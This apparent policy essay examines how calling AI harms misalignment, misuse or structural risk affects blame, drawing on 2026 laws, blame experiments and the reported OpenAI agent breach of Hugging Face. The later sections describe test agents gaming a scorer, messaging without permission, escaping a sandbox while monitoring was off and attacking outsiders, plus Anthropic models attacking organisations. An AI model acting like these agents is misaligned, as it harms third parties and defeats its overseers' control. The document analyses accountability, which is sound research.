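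The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "systemic risk" for the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. EU rules count loss of control as a systemic risk, but include mass unemployment only if someone can connect it to the special capabilities of the most advanced models. The difference probably doesn't reflect opposing schools of thought, since Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and also helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code's drafters had to use a definition that the AI Act had already fixed.

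The report's meaning of "systemic" is closer to structural risk, but not identical to it. If one company supplied most of the AI that replaced a country's office workers, the effect on jobs would be systemic in the report's sense, but it might not be structural by DeepMind's test, because a decision by that company might have prevented much of it.

### Employers, competitors and states

Lawmakers deal with some structural harm through older branches of law, which often place duties on someone other than the AI developer. For example, California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

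If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with supporting information, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the employer can't use a result that nobody can corroborate, and must tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system. The duty falls on the employer even if another company built the software. In the committee's analysis of SB 947, "employer" includes someone who controls working conditions through an agent.

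An unfair dismissal may be a mistake by the software or what the employer wanted, and neither is structural in itself. But the pressure behind it can be structural, because an employer that pays managers to check every decision has higher costs than a rival that lets the software decide. SB 947 applies to all of these employers at once, so careful ones are at less of a disadvantage. The bill is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring, promotion and contractors.

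SB 951, which he signed with it, comes closer to addressing gradual harm. From January 2027, an employer that must already give notice of a mass layoff has to disclose if AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused it. The notice must identify the jobs and the tasks being automated, and a state agency will publish summaries. Employers don't have to keep workers or pay for the harm, but the summaries could reveal a trend across hundreds of companies, even though none of their layoffs would count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed them because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

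The distinction between developers and employers could become more important if Congress acts, which has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on AI developers (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, so a law like SB 947 would probably be safer than one like SB 315. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, now wants stronger state laws to survive as well. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what they will do about AI.

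A category may also affect which government acts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told a panel in December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states should keep control of fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia still opposes the three-year limit on state laws in the proposed federal act. Under his division, calling a danger catastrophic would move responsibility for it from the states to the federal government.

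Competition law usually treats more competition as the solution. Its duties fall on companies that dominate a market, want to merge, or make agreements with their rivals. It may help with concentrated power, but it's less useful when a race between developers leads them all to cut testing. It could even discourage them from agreeing on a solution.

If ten developers agreed to test every model for four weeks, US authorities might ask whether they were restraining trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers needed a ban on competitive bidding to protect public safety. A shared testing standard is a much milder restriction, and a court might well allow it, but developers would still face less legal risk if a legislature imposed the standard on them.

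When the competitors are countries, the law has to bind governments. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires the states that join it to protect their democratic processes, including people's ability to take part in public debate. This requirement is closer to the political side of gradual disempowerment than anything in the American definitions. But the convention doesn't cover national defence, so it can't restrain the military competition that worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

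### From Safety to Security

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which allows a more direct test of whether a label affects an institution's work. The institute studies and tests models but can't impose duties on the companies that make them. If the label had an effect, the institute should have shifted towards misuse by criminals and hostile states, and away from misalignment and effects on society.

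The institute began with a broad remit. Its founding document listed persuasion, psychological effects and biased outputs among the subjects the institute planned to test. Around the same time, before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) grouped the risks as misuse, loss of control and societal harms.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject and adding a team on criminal misuse.

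The institute continued to work on misalignment. In April 2025, it published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether AI agents could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Its research agenda the following month included both alignment and control, and in July it launched the Alignment Project, which became much larger than its programme on systemic safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December covered loss of control alongside weapons and hacking.

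The institute also continued some research on society. In 2025, its researchers and their colleagues published an experiment on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants. The trends report covered emotional reliance on chatbots, and found that about a third of the British people surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year. Of the subjects in the founding document, the institute was therefore still studying persuasion and psychological effects, but bias, which ministers had specifically excluded, wasn't among the report's main subjects.

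This counts against the idea that a new name is enough to push misalignment off an organisation's agenda. It is weaker evidence about bias and criminal misuse, because ministers announced the name and the new priorities together, and the instruction to stop focusing on bias could have had the same effect under the old name. "Security" also proved nearly as flexible as "alignment" is for funders, since a model that escapes its developer's control is easy to describe as a security problem, although biased decisions about loans or jobs are harder to describe that way. Separating the effect of the name from that of the instructions would require the institute's internal plans from January 2025, which would show whether it had already intended to expand its alignment research and how much work on bias it had to give up.

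## Whether the label changes whom people hold responsible

Legislators can define a category in a statute, but jurors, voters and newspaper readers also decide whom to hold responsible for a disaster. Critics of alignment language worry that these people in particular may blame a developer less after hearing that its model went rogue. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the label between misalignment, misuse and structural risk. A large expert survey, some older research on news and metaphor, and a few recent experiments on blame for AI each cover part of the question.

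### What 272 experts expect of developers and governments

The survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

For each of 24 risks, the experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, organisations that deploy AI, infrastructure providers, governance actors (such as governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and people whom AI affects even if they don't use it.

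General-purpose developers and governance actors received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Affected people mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable.

None of the 24 risks is called "structural", but about seven of them fit the description: competition between developers, governance failure, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, the devaluation of human effort, environmental harm, and interactions among many AI systems. If the experts had thought that nobody in particular was responsible for structural risks, they should have given these seven much lower ratings. But nearly all 24 risks followed the same pattern, so at most a few of these seven could have been exceptions.

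However, the experts may have agreed less about structural risks. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if, among other things, at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median. Experts reached a consensus that general-purpose developers were highly responsible for most risks, particularly those involving malicious use or the safety of AI systems. Some of their comments on job losses suggest why structural risks might be more contentious. One expert argued that chatbot makers shouldn't have to protect call-centre workers, just as makers of solar cells don't have to look after coal miners. The expert thought the call centres that adopted the chatbots should protect the workers.

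The experts also thought people could make competition less dangerous. On average, they gave it a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or $100bn in losses) within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, their estimate fell to 7 per cent. For misalignment, the same measures lowered it from about 17 to 9 per cent. These are subjective guesses, but they suggest that the experts thought people could do at least as much about competition as about misaligned models.

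The evidence so far concerns responsibility for preventing harm. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to address a risk, its capability to do so and its causal influence on the harm, and the experts gave one rating for all three. They weren't judging anyone's past conduct, so the ratings don't measure blame.

The comments on weapons and cyberattacks show the difference between being able to prevent an attack and being to blame for it. One expert called users "minimally responsible" because they don't control how a system is built or repaired. That is reasonable as a judgment about who can prevent an attack, but nobody would call the person who ordered one minimally responsible. Another expert, writing about fraud, complained that holding regulators responsible for AI risks was like holding judges responsible for crimes. Most of the panel still rated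 regulators as highly responsible, presumably because they were thinking about prevention.

The survey is also a poor test of labels. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the 68 who claimed expertise in competition weren't the same group as the 125 who claimed it in misalignment. The definitions may also have influenced the experts, because both direct attention to developers. The competition definition mentions AI developers, and the misalignment definition mentions that people may introduce the problem during design, whereas critics of structural explanations are more worried about descriptions that name nobody.

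The researchers warn that shared responsibility can become an "accountability sink", in which nobody is responsible because everyone is. Their ratings couldn't measure this, because an expert could give a 5 to both developers and governments, and each might still wait for the other to act.

### Stories about events and stories about conditions

*Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, is the best-known research on how news affects whom people hold responsible. Iyengar distinguished episodic reports, which describe a particular event or person, from thematic ones, which describe general conditions. In his experiments, adults from Suffolk County, New York, watched television news that included either an episodic or a thematic report on a problem, then explained in their own words what had caused the problem and what could be done about it.

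Iyengar found that viewers were more likely to hold poor people responsible for their own situation after seeing a report that followed one poor person, and more likely to name society or the government after seeing a report on national trends. The pattern was similar for terrorism, but viewers attributed unemployment to economic conditions whichever report they had seen. People may be harder to influence when they already have a settled explanation.

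A news story about the hypothetical blackout would probably be episodic if it focused on the agent or the customer, and thematic if it focused on the race between developers. Iyengar's results are somewhat encouraging for people who prefer the structural label, because viewers of thematic reports still assigned responsibility. He worried more about episodic news, which he thought let politicians avoid blame.

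The comparison is imperfect because the individuals in Iyengar's poverty reports had very little power, whereas a thematic report on the blackout could shift blame away from a rich company that cut its safety tests. Someone who answers "society" may also not expect any particular person to do anything. And because Iyengar's two kinds of report contained different facts, his experiments can't separate the effect of a label from the effect of information.

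Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky came closer to isolating the effect of the wording in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Participants read a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Some versions called crime a beast and others a virus, but the statistics were the same. In one experiment with several hundred people, roughly 70 per cent of those who read the beast version wanted tougher enforcement, compared with about 55 per cent of those who read the virus version. The rest preferred social reform. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when explaining their choice.

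Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version without a metaphor and, in two of the experiments, asked for people's preferences before they read the text. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their original study, so the answer options no longer divided people in the same way. With updated materials, they found an effect again.

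A single word may therefore change which remedy people prefer, but the effect seems to depend on the experimental materials and on what people already believe. These experiments are more relevant to claims about law and funding than about blame, because participants chose policies and didn't judge anyone. They also used familiar words, such as "beast". "Misalignment" may mean nothing to most people until someone explains it, and the explanation could then matter more than the word.

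### Calling an AI an artist

An experiment on art provides more direct evidence about AI. In 2018, Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 after promoting it as the work of an algorithm, although people had written the code, trained the system and chosen the picture. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used a similar story to test whether describing the AI differently would change how much responsibility people assigned to the humans involved.

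Some participants read about an AI tool that a human artist used, while others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and led to a fine, depending on the version. Based on the reported statistics, the study had at least 320 participants.

People who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had developed the system, and less to the human artist, than people who read about a tool. Going by the published statistics, the difference was about 0.38 standard deviations for the human artist and 0.35 for the technologist, which are small to medium effects by the usual convention. The effects didn't depend on whether the story ended in a sale or a fine, so they seem to apply to blame as well as credit.

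This is evidence that talking about an AI's agency doesn't simply move responsibility from people to the machine. Here it moved some responsibility from the AI's user to the person who built it. In the blackout, the customer corresponds roughly to the artist and the developer to the technologist, so calling the agent "rogue" might lead people to hold the customer less responsible and the developer more.

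However, the artist in the story also trained the algorithm, as a frontier developer does, so the developer combines parts of both roles. Epstein and colleagues also made the AI artist both behave more independently and sound more human, so they can't tell which change mattered. And the story involved only a copyright fine, whereas people may look harder for a culprit in a national emergency.

Later work confirms that people assign responsibility to machines. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that participants assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous AI systems and robots than to supervised ones, even though they mostly thought the machines were unaware of their actions. A fine or prison sentence has no effect on such a system, so any blame assigned to it may have no practical consequences.

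People seem to blame machines less than they blame humans or companies. In Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision about farming, according to Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). A company might therefore benefit if the public believed that its AI agent had made a decision that the company had actually made.

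### Blame for a hacked bank account

Carro and Lagnado ran the experiments closest to the question. They recruited British and American participants online and told them about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

One of the experiments had three versions, with 52 to 56 people in each. In the misuse version, the user orders the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In one misalignment version, the user only asks for money and the AI chooses to steal it. In the other misalignment version, the AI starts to seek power and decides for itself that it needs money.

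| What happens | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI seeks power and chooses hacking | 49 | 73 |

The gap between user and AI in the misuse version was a large 0.96 standard deviations of the difference between each person's two ratings. In the misalignment versions it was 0.48 and 0.44 in the opposite direction. The last two rows are almost identical, so people blamed the AI about as much for wanting power as for choosing a crime. If that result holds more generally, the most dramatic stories about rogue AI may not lead people to blame the AI much more than stories about an agent that breaks the law to finish a task.

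These results show that people distinguish misuse from misalignment without being taught the terms. But the stories describe different events, so the results don't show that the terms themselves have any effect. Whatever the label, a user who orders a crime deserves more blame than one who asks for money.

A later experiment, with about 80 people in each version, added the developer. In the misuse version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of its competitors. In the misalignment version, the developer hadn't done the tests, and the user left the AI unsupervised. Both stories closely resemble the blackout.

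Participants considered the developer an important cause in both the misuse and misalignment versions, and their ratings of the developer for cause and blame didn't differ significantly between the two. In the misuse version, they blamed the user more than the developer but thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm. In the misalignment version, they rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes, even though the AI did the hacking.

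This is probably the best evidence against the fear that an agent's misalignment shields the company behind it from blame. But with groups of this size, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference. The developer's behaviour also changed between the versions, and a company that ignores alarming test results arguably deserves more blame than one that never tests. If participants thought so, the added blame could have hidden a reduction caused by misalignment.

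The participants also knew exactly what the developer had done wrong, which the public often doesn't, especially in the first days after a disaster. A company that announces that its agent "behaved unexpectedly" could still escape blame by leaving out the cancelled tests.

Mentioning the developer mainly helped the user, whose ratings fell compared with the earlier experiment, significantly so in the misalignment version. Ratings of the AI barely changed. The result was similar when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the misalignment version, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had still only asked for money.

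That difference is large and seems to come almost entirely from the description. But the two groups took part in separate experiments, and their average ages were about 38 and 45, so some of the difference could be due to who took part. If the result is real, it supports part of the worry about many hands, since people blamed the user less when the story contained more contributors. The developer experiment suggests that people can still hold someone responsible, because they can place a lot of blame on the added contributor.

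None of the experiments has a version that presents the harm as structural. Competition appears only as the developer's motive in the misuse story, and participants didn't rate the competitors, the regulator or the banks with weak security. The experiments therefore provide no evidence for or against the view that structural explanations leave no one responsible.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other harms

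A label could also affect responsibility indirectly, by changing which harms people worry about. The distraction argument claims that talk of extinction does this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and questions the causal claims in those steps. For instance, critics say that talk of existential risk increased investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk.

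In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried participants more to begin with.

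The large sample makes this good evidence against a strong distraction effect on the public, at least from brief exposure to the news. Years of such coverage might have a different effect. The result also covers only concern, and a person can stay equally worried about biased hiring software while changing their mind about who should answer for it. Critics who make the distraction argument are often thinking of ministers, funders and researchers, whose limited budgets and time make it harder for them to prioritize two problems than for a reader to worry about both.

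The experiment suggests that a story about misaligned AI doesn't necessarily make people forget about misuse or structural harm. It can't show how people would describe a single disaster involving all three, because the headlines were about different dangers.

### An experiment with the blackout

The blackout would be a good basis for the missing experiment. Everyone would read the same one-page account of the customer's order, the agent's attack, the shortened tests, the rivals' similar tests and the grid operator's cost-cutting. The facts would appear in random order, so that no party benefited from coming last. Only the headline and one closing sentence would differ between groups. Three groups would each read that investigators had classified the blackout under a different label (misalignment, misuse or structural risk), with a one-line definition of the term. A fourth group would read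 no classification.

Participants would then rate the agent, the customer, the developer, its rivals, the grid operator and the regulator on three separate questions: who caused the blackout, who should be punished or pay for it, and who should prevent the next one. The Delphi survey combined questions like these, but people could easily answer each one differently. The ratings shouldn't have to add up to 100, because the worry is that structural explanations might reduce the total blame.

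If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 points, each group would need about 400 people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a six-point difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The whole experiment would therefore need about 1,600 people, and somewhat more to allow for comparing several pairs of groups. This is far more than Carro and Lagnado recruited, but well below the number Hoes and Gilardi did.

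The developer's rating for punishment would be the main test of the criticism that alignment language protects developers. If it were clearly lower under "misalignment" than with no classification, the label would be protecting the developer. If it were lower only under "misuse", the critics' concern would apply to that label instead. If it were lower under "structural risk", the ratings for the rivals and the regulator would show whether blame had shifted to them. If their ratings rose to match the developer's drop, the label would have spread responsibility without reducing it overall. If everyone's rating fell, the critics of structural explanations would have a strong case.

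An experiment like this might find very little, because participants would have all the facts. A label may have more influence earlier, when someone decides which facts to report. To test that, researchers could give journalists the full file on the blackout, again with randomly assigned classifications, and ask each for a 200-word story. They could count how many stories mentioned the shortened tests, then show the stories to new participants and ask who was to blame. If journalists who read "misalignment" left out the tests more often, and their readers blamed the developer less, the label would protect the developer even though it made no difference to people who knew all the facts.

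## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were labelled and who answered for them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As in the hypothetical blackout, the agents went far beyond their task and attacked an outsider, after people at the developer had missed several warnings. The main difference is that no malicious customer was involved. The case shows which explanations people chose when money and legal liability were at stake. It can't replace an experiment on labels, because the people who labelled the incident also chose which facts to mention.

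The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, inside a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it had switched off certain safeguards to measure what the models could really do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and get online. The research group METR investigated with help from another, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Hugging Face said the agents gained access to five customer datasets, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI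 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### From "security incident" to misalignment

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it called the attack a "security incident during model evaluation". In other early descriptions, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task, and the blogger Simon Willison called the incident an "accidental attack" (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If the attack was accidental, it would count as a mistake in Google DeepMind's scheme.

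The agents' written reasoning makes "mistake" a hard label to defend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but still wanted the solution to its task. Other agents refused to take part, and one described what was happening as "clearly unethical". METR also found agents that joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. "Misalignment" therefore fits much better, and OpenAI itself was using the word by 26 August.

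Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that reviews of the logs from the year's incidents showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. He also said that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do (Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026)). OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both descriptions are partly right about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, but not Hugging Face.

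### Four kinds of cause

OpenAI blames four patterns of misalignment: the agents cheated to earn rewards, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. The DeepMind paper describes how misalignment can begin this way, with a developer rewarding the wrong behaviour.

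OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answer, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Both accounts describe agents trying to cheat on a test, so the label is the same, but the remedy might differ. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to find out how the scorer works.

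The test, ExploitGym, also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had said some tasks might be impossible. Several commenters on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* put much of the blame on such tasks, and two of them wanted developers to stop using the test.

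Containment failed partly because the agents found previously unknown software flaws, but OpenAI also had safeguards that weren't running. It monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but didn't do so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the test.

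The OpenAI case resembles Uber's disabled brake. OpenAI had a good reason to remove safeguards that stop a model from hacking, since they would have hidden what the model could do. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since someone can read a model's reasoning without lowering its score. The case also shows why Google's policy requires some safeguards against misalignment before a model is released, because OpenAI's customers had protections that its own test environment lacked.

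OpenAI staff missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests two days later, while the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised these warnings, and the security research firm IANS labelled the breach an incident response failure in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

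OpenAI doesn't list competition among the causes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, came closest to naming it when he sued the company on 16 November and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

| Stated cause | Who gives it | Category | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
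| Agents cheated, persisted and collaborated without permission | OpenAI, METR | Misalignment | Training models to stop safely and distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Many test tasks were probably impossible | OpenAI, METR, LessWrong commenters | Human error in designing or choosing the test | Rewarding models that report broken tasks |
| The sandbox had unknown flaws, and monitoring was off | OpenAI | Failed containment | Stronger isolation and compulsory monitoring of its more capable models |
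| Staff didn't act on warnings | OpenAI, Axios, IANS | Human error | Clearer rules on when to raise an alarm and who can stop a run |
| The company put growth ahead of safety | Bonta | Competitive pressure | A temporary pause in some training |

OpenAI therefore used the misalignment label and also reported its own failures, at least in its August reports. The responses also cover more than alignment research. The last row is the weakest match, because a pause at one company doesn't change the pressure on it to catch up afterwards.

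OpenAI probably could have prevented the attack with monitoring it already owned and staff who were ready to act on an alert. Staff readiness matters because staff did get an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The attack therefore doesn't look structural if we ask only whether one company could have prevented it, but whether the risk of such attacks is structural depends on what was happening at other companies.

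### What METR could investigate

METR's account is the main check on OpenAI's, but OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. Three investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and could remove most non-public information from their report. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned remedies.

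The investigators could therefore explain the agents' behaviour in detail, but they weren't asked to judge the managers. That is why their report contains a lot about misalignment and very little about human error. It doesn't mean they found the managers blameless.

METR relies on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It also had to rely heavily on AI to read the agents' very long records. The LessWrong commenters noted that METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

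One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call the report independent, and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as the NTSB. If companies wouldn't agree, the commenter thought legislators should consider requiring this after serious incidents. METR has also asked for more thorough investigations, preferably by independent researchers (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR's central questions are what motives led an AI system to misbehave and how training and deployment produced them. An NTSB-style inquiry would also cover who decided to keep the test running.

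### Who bore the costs

OpenAI imposed the first consequences on itself. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and alignment work and put its largest planned training run on hold, where it remained when the company published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI describes the cost as significant but gives no figure.

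State officials were already blaming OpenAI by then. Earlier in August, a coalition of attorneys general had written to demand transparency, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena citing a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Some of these statements were careless. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, although the model behind most of the attack was for internal use only.

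The federal inquiries have moved more slowly. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened one into OpenAI. The FTC's inquiry, which became public on 30 September, covers the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the inquiry to scrutiny of incidents that companies hadn't previously disclosed. In October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information of more than 50 pages each and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of 4 November, it had announced no formal action against either company.

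The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal investigations in December or January. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but the sources said the Commission might still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales.

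California has gone furthest, accusing OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the public shares. Neither claim requires the state to prove that a model was misaligned. California wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, binding orders to change OpenAI's practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

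The penalties could be trivial. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, roughly the value of the free computing credits that METR estimates its investigation used. A court could count far more violations if it decided that OpenAI had misled its customers. An order to change how the company tests its models might also cost much more than the penalties.

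Many others helped to cause the attack in the broad sense that Porter and colleagues use, including the designers of an unsuitable test, the makers of flawed software and the users who left their login details exposed. The suit names only the two OpenAI organisations, not the staff who let the test continue in June. In the Uber case, by contrast, prosecutors charged the person closest to the harm.

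### "Misconfiguration" at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency described the tests as "misconfigured", which suggests that the fault was in the set-up. That may well be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the models attacked, since a misconfigured test can give a model access to the internet without giving it a reason to attack anyone.

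OpenAI emphasised misalignment and this account of Anthropic's tests emphasised misconfiguration, yet the FTC and the European Commission have requested information from both companies. The choice of label doesn't seem to have mattered much to regulators so far. According to Infobae, Anthropic also revealed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July, and The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had tried to fill in visa forms on a State Department website.

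METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, which makes it less likely that the attack on Hugging Face resulted only from one developer's carelessness. But the cause could be ignorance across the field rather than competition. To tell which, an investigator would need to know whether companies understood the danger but delayed monitoring to save time. California may be able to find out whether OpenAI did this if the court lets it see the company's internal messages.

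Some nonprofit groups would rather hold several companies responsible at once. They have sued Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, claiming that the companies knowingly build technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to a news summary alongside CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. Because the groups allege a danger that all three companies create, their claim will be a useful test of whether a court can handle shared responsibility before a catastrophe happens.

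### Whether the label excused OpenAI

OpenAI's response to California's lawsuit combines the two kinds of excuse that critics worry about. It presents the failure as a technical problem and as one shared across the industry. The company's spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, and that the suit seems to target it alone for a problem that all the leading labs have recognised.

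OpenAI's technical report also makes the attack seem hard to foresee, calling it "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" that involved a rare combination of events. Yet the same report describes cheating for rewards as a long-standing problem that affects all the most capable language models. OpenAI could reasonably have been surprised by how far its agents went, but not by their cheating.

California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Bonta also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings have become evidence against the company, because a developer that has often said its models might behave dangerously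 can't easily claim that nobody could have known. Krueger made a similar argument about accidents.

Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", but his complaint says that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks, try to deceive their monitors and carry out unauthorised cyberattacks (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI calls this kind of behaviour misalignment, while Bonta treats it as a defect in the company's products and testing. Bonk's (2026) headline, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, uses the word "rogue" but still names OpenAI as the party being sued.

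So the misalignment label didn't prevent official action. This is fairly good evidence against the strongest form of the claim that alignment language protects developers, but it comes from only a few incidents, and much of what we know about them comes from the companies involved. We also can't tell whether officials would have acted sooner or more harshly if OpenAI had called the attack negligence from the start.

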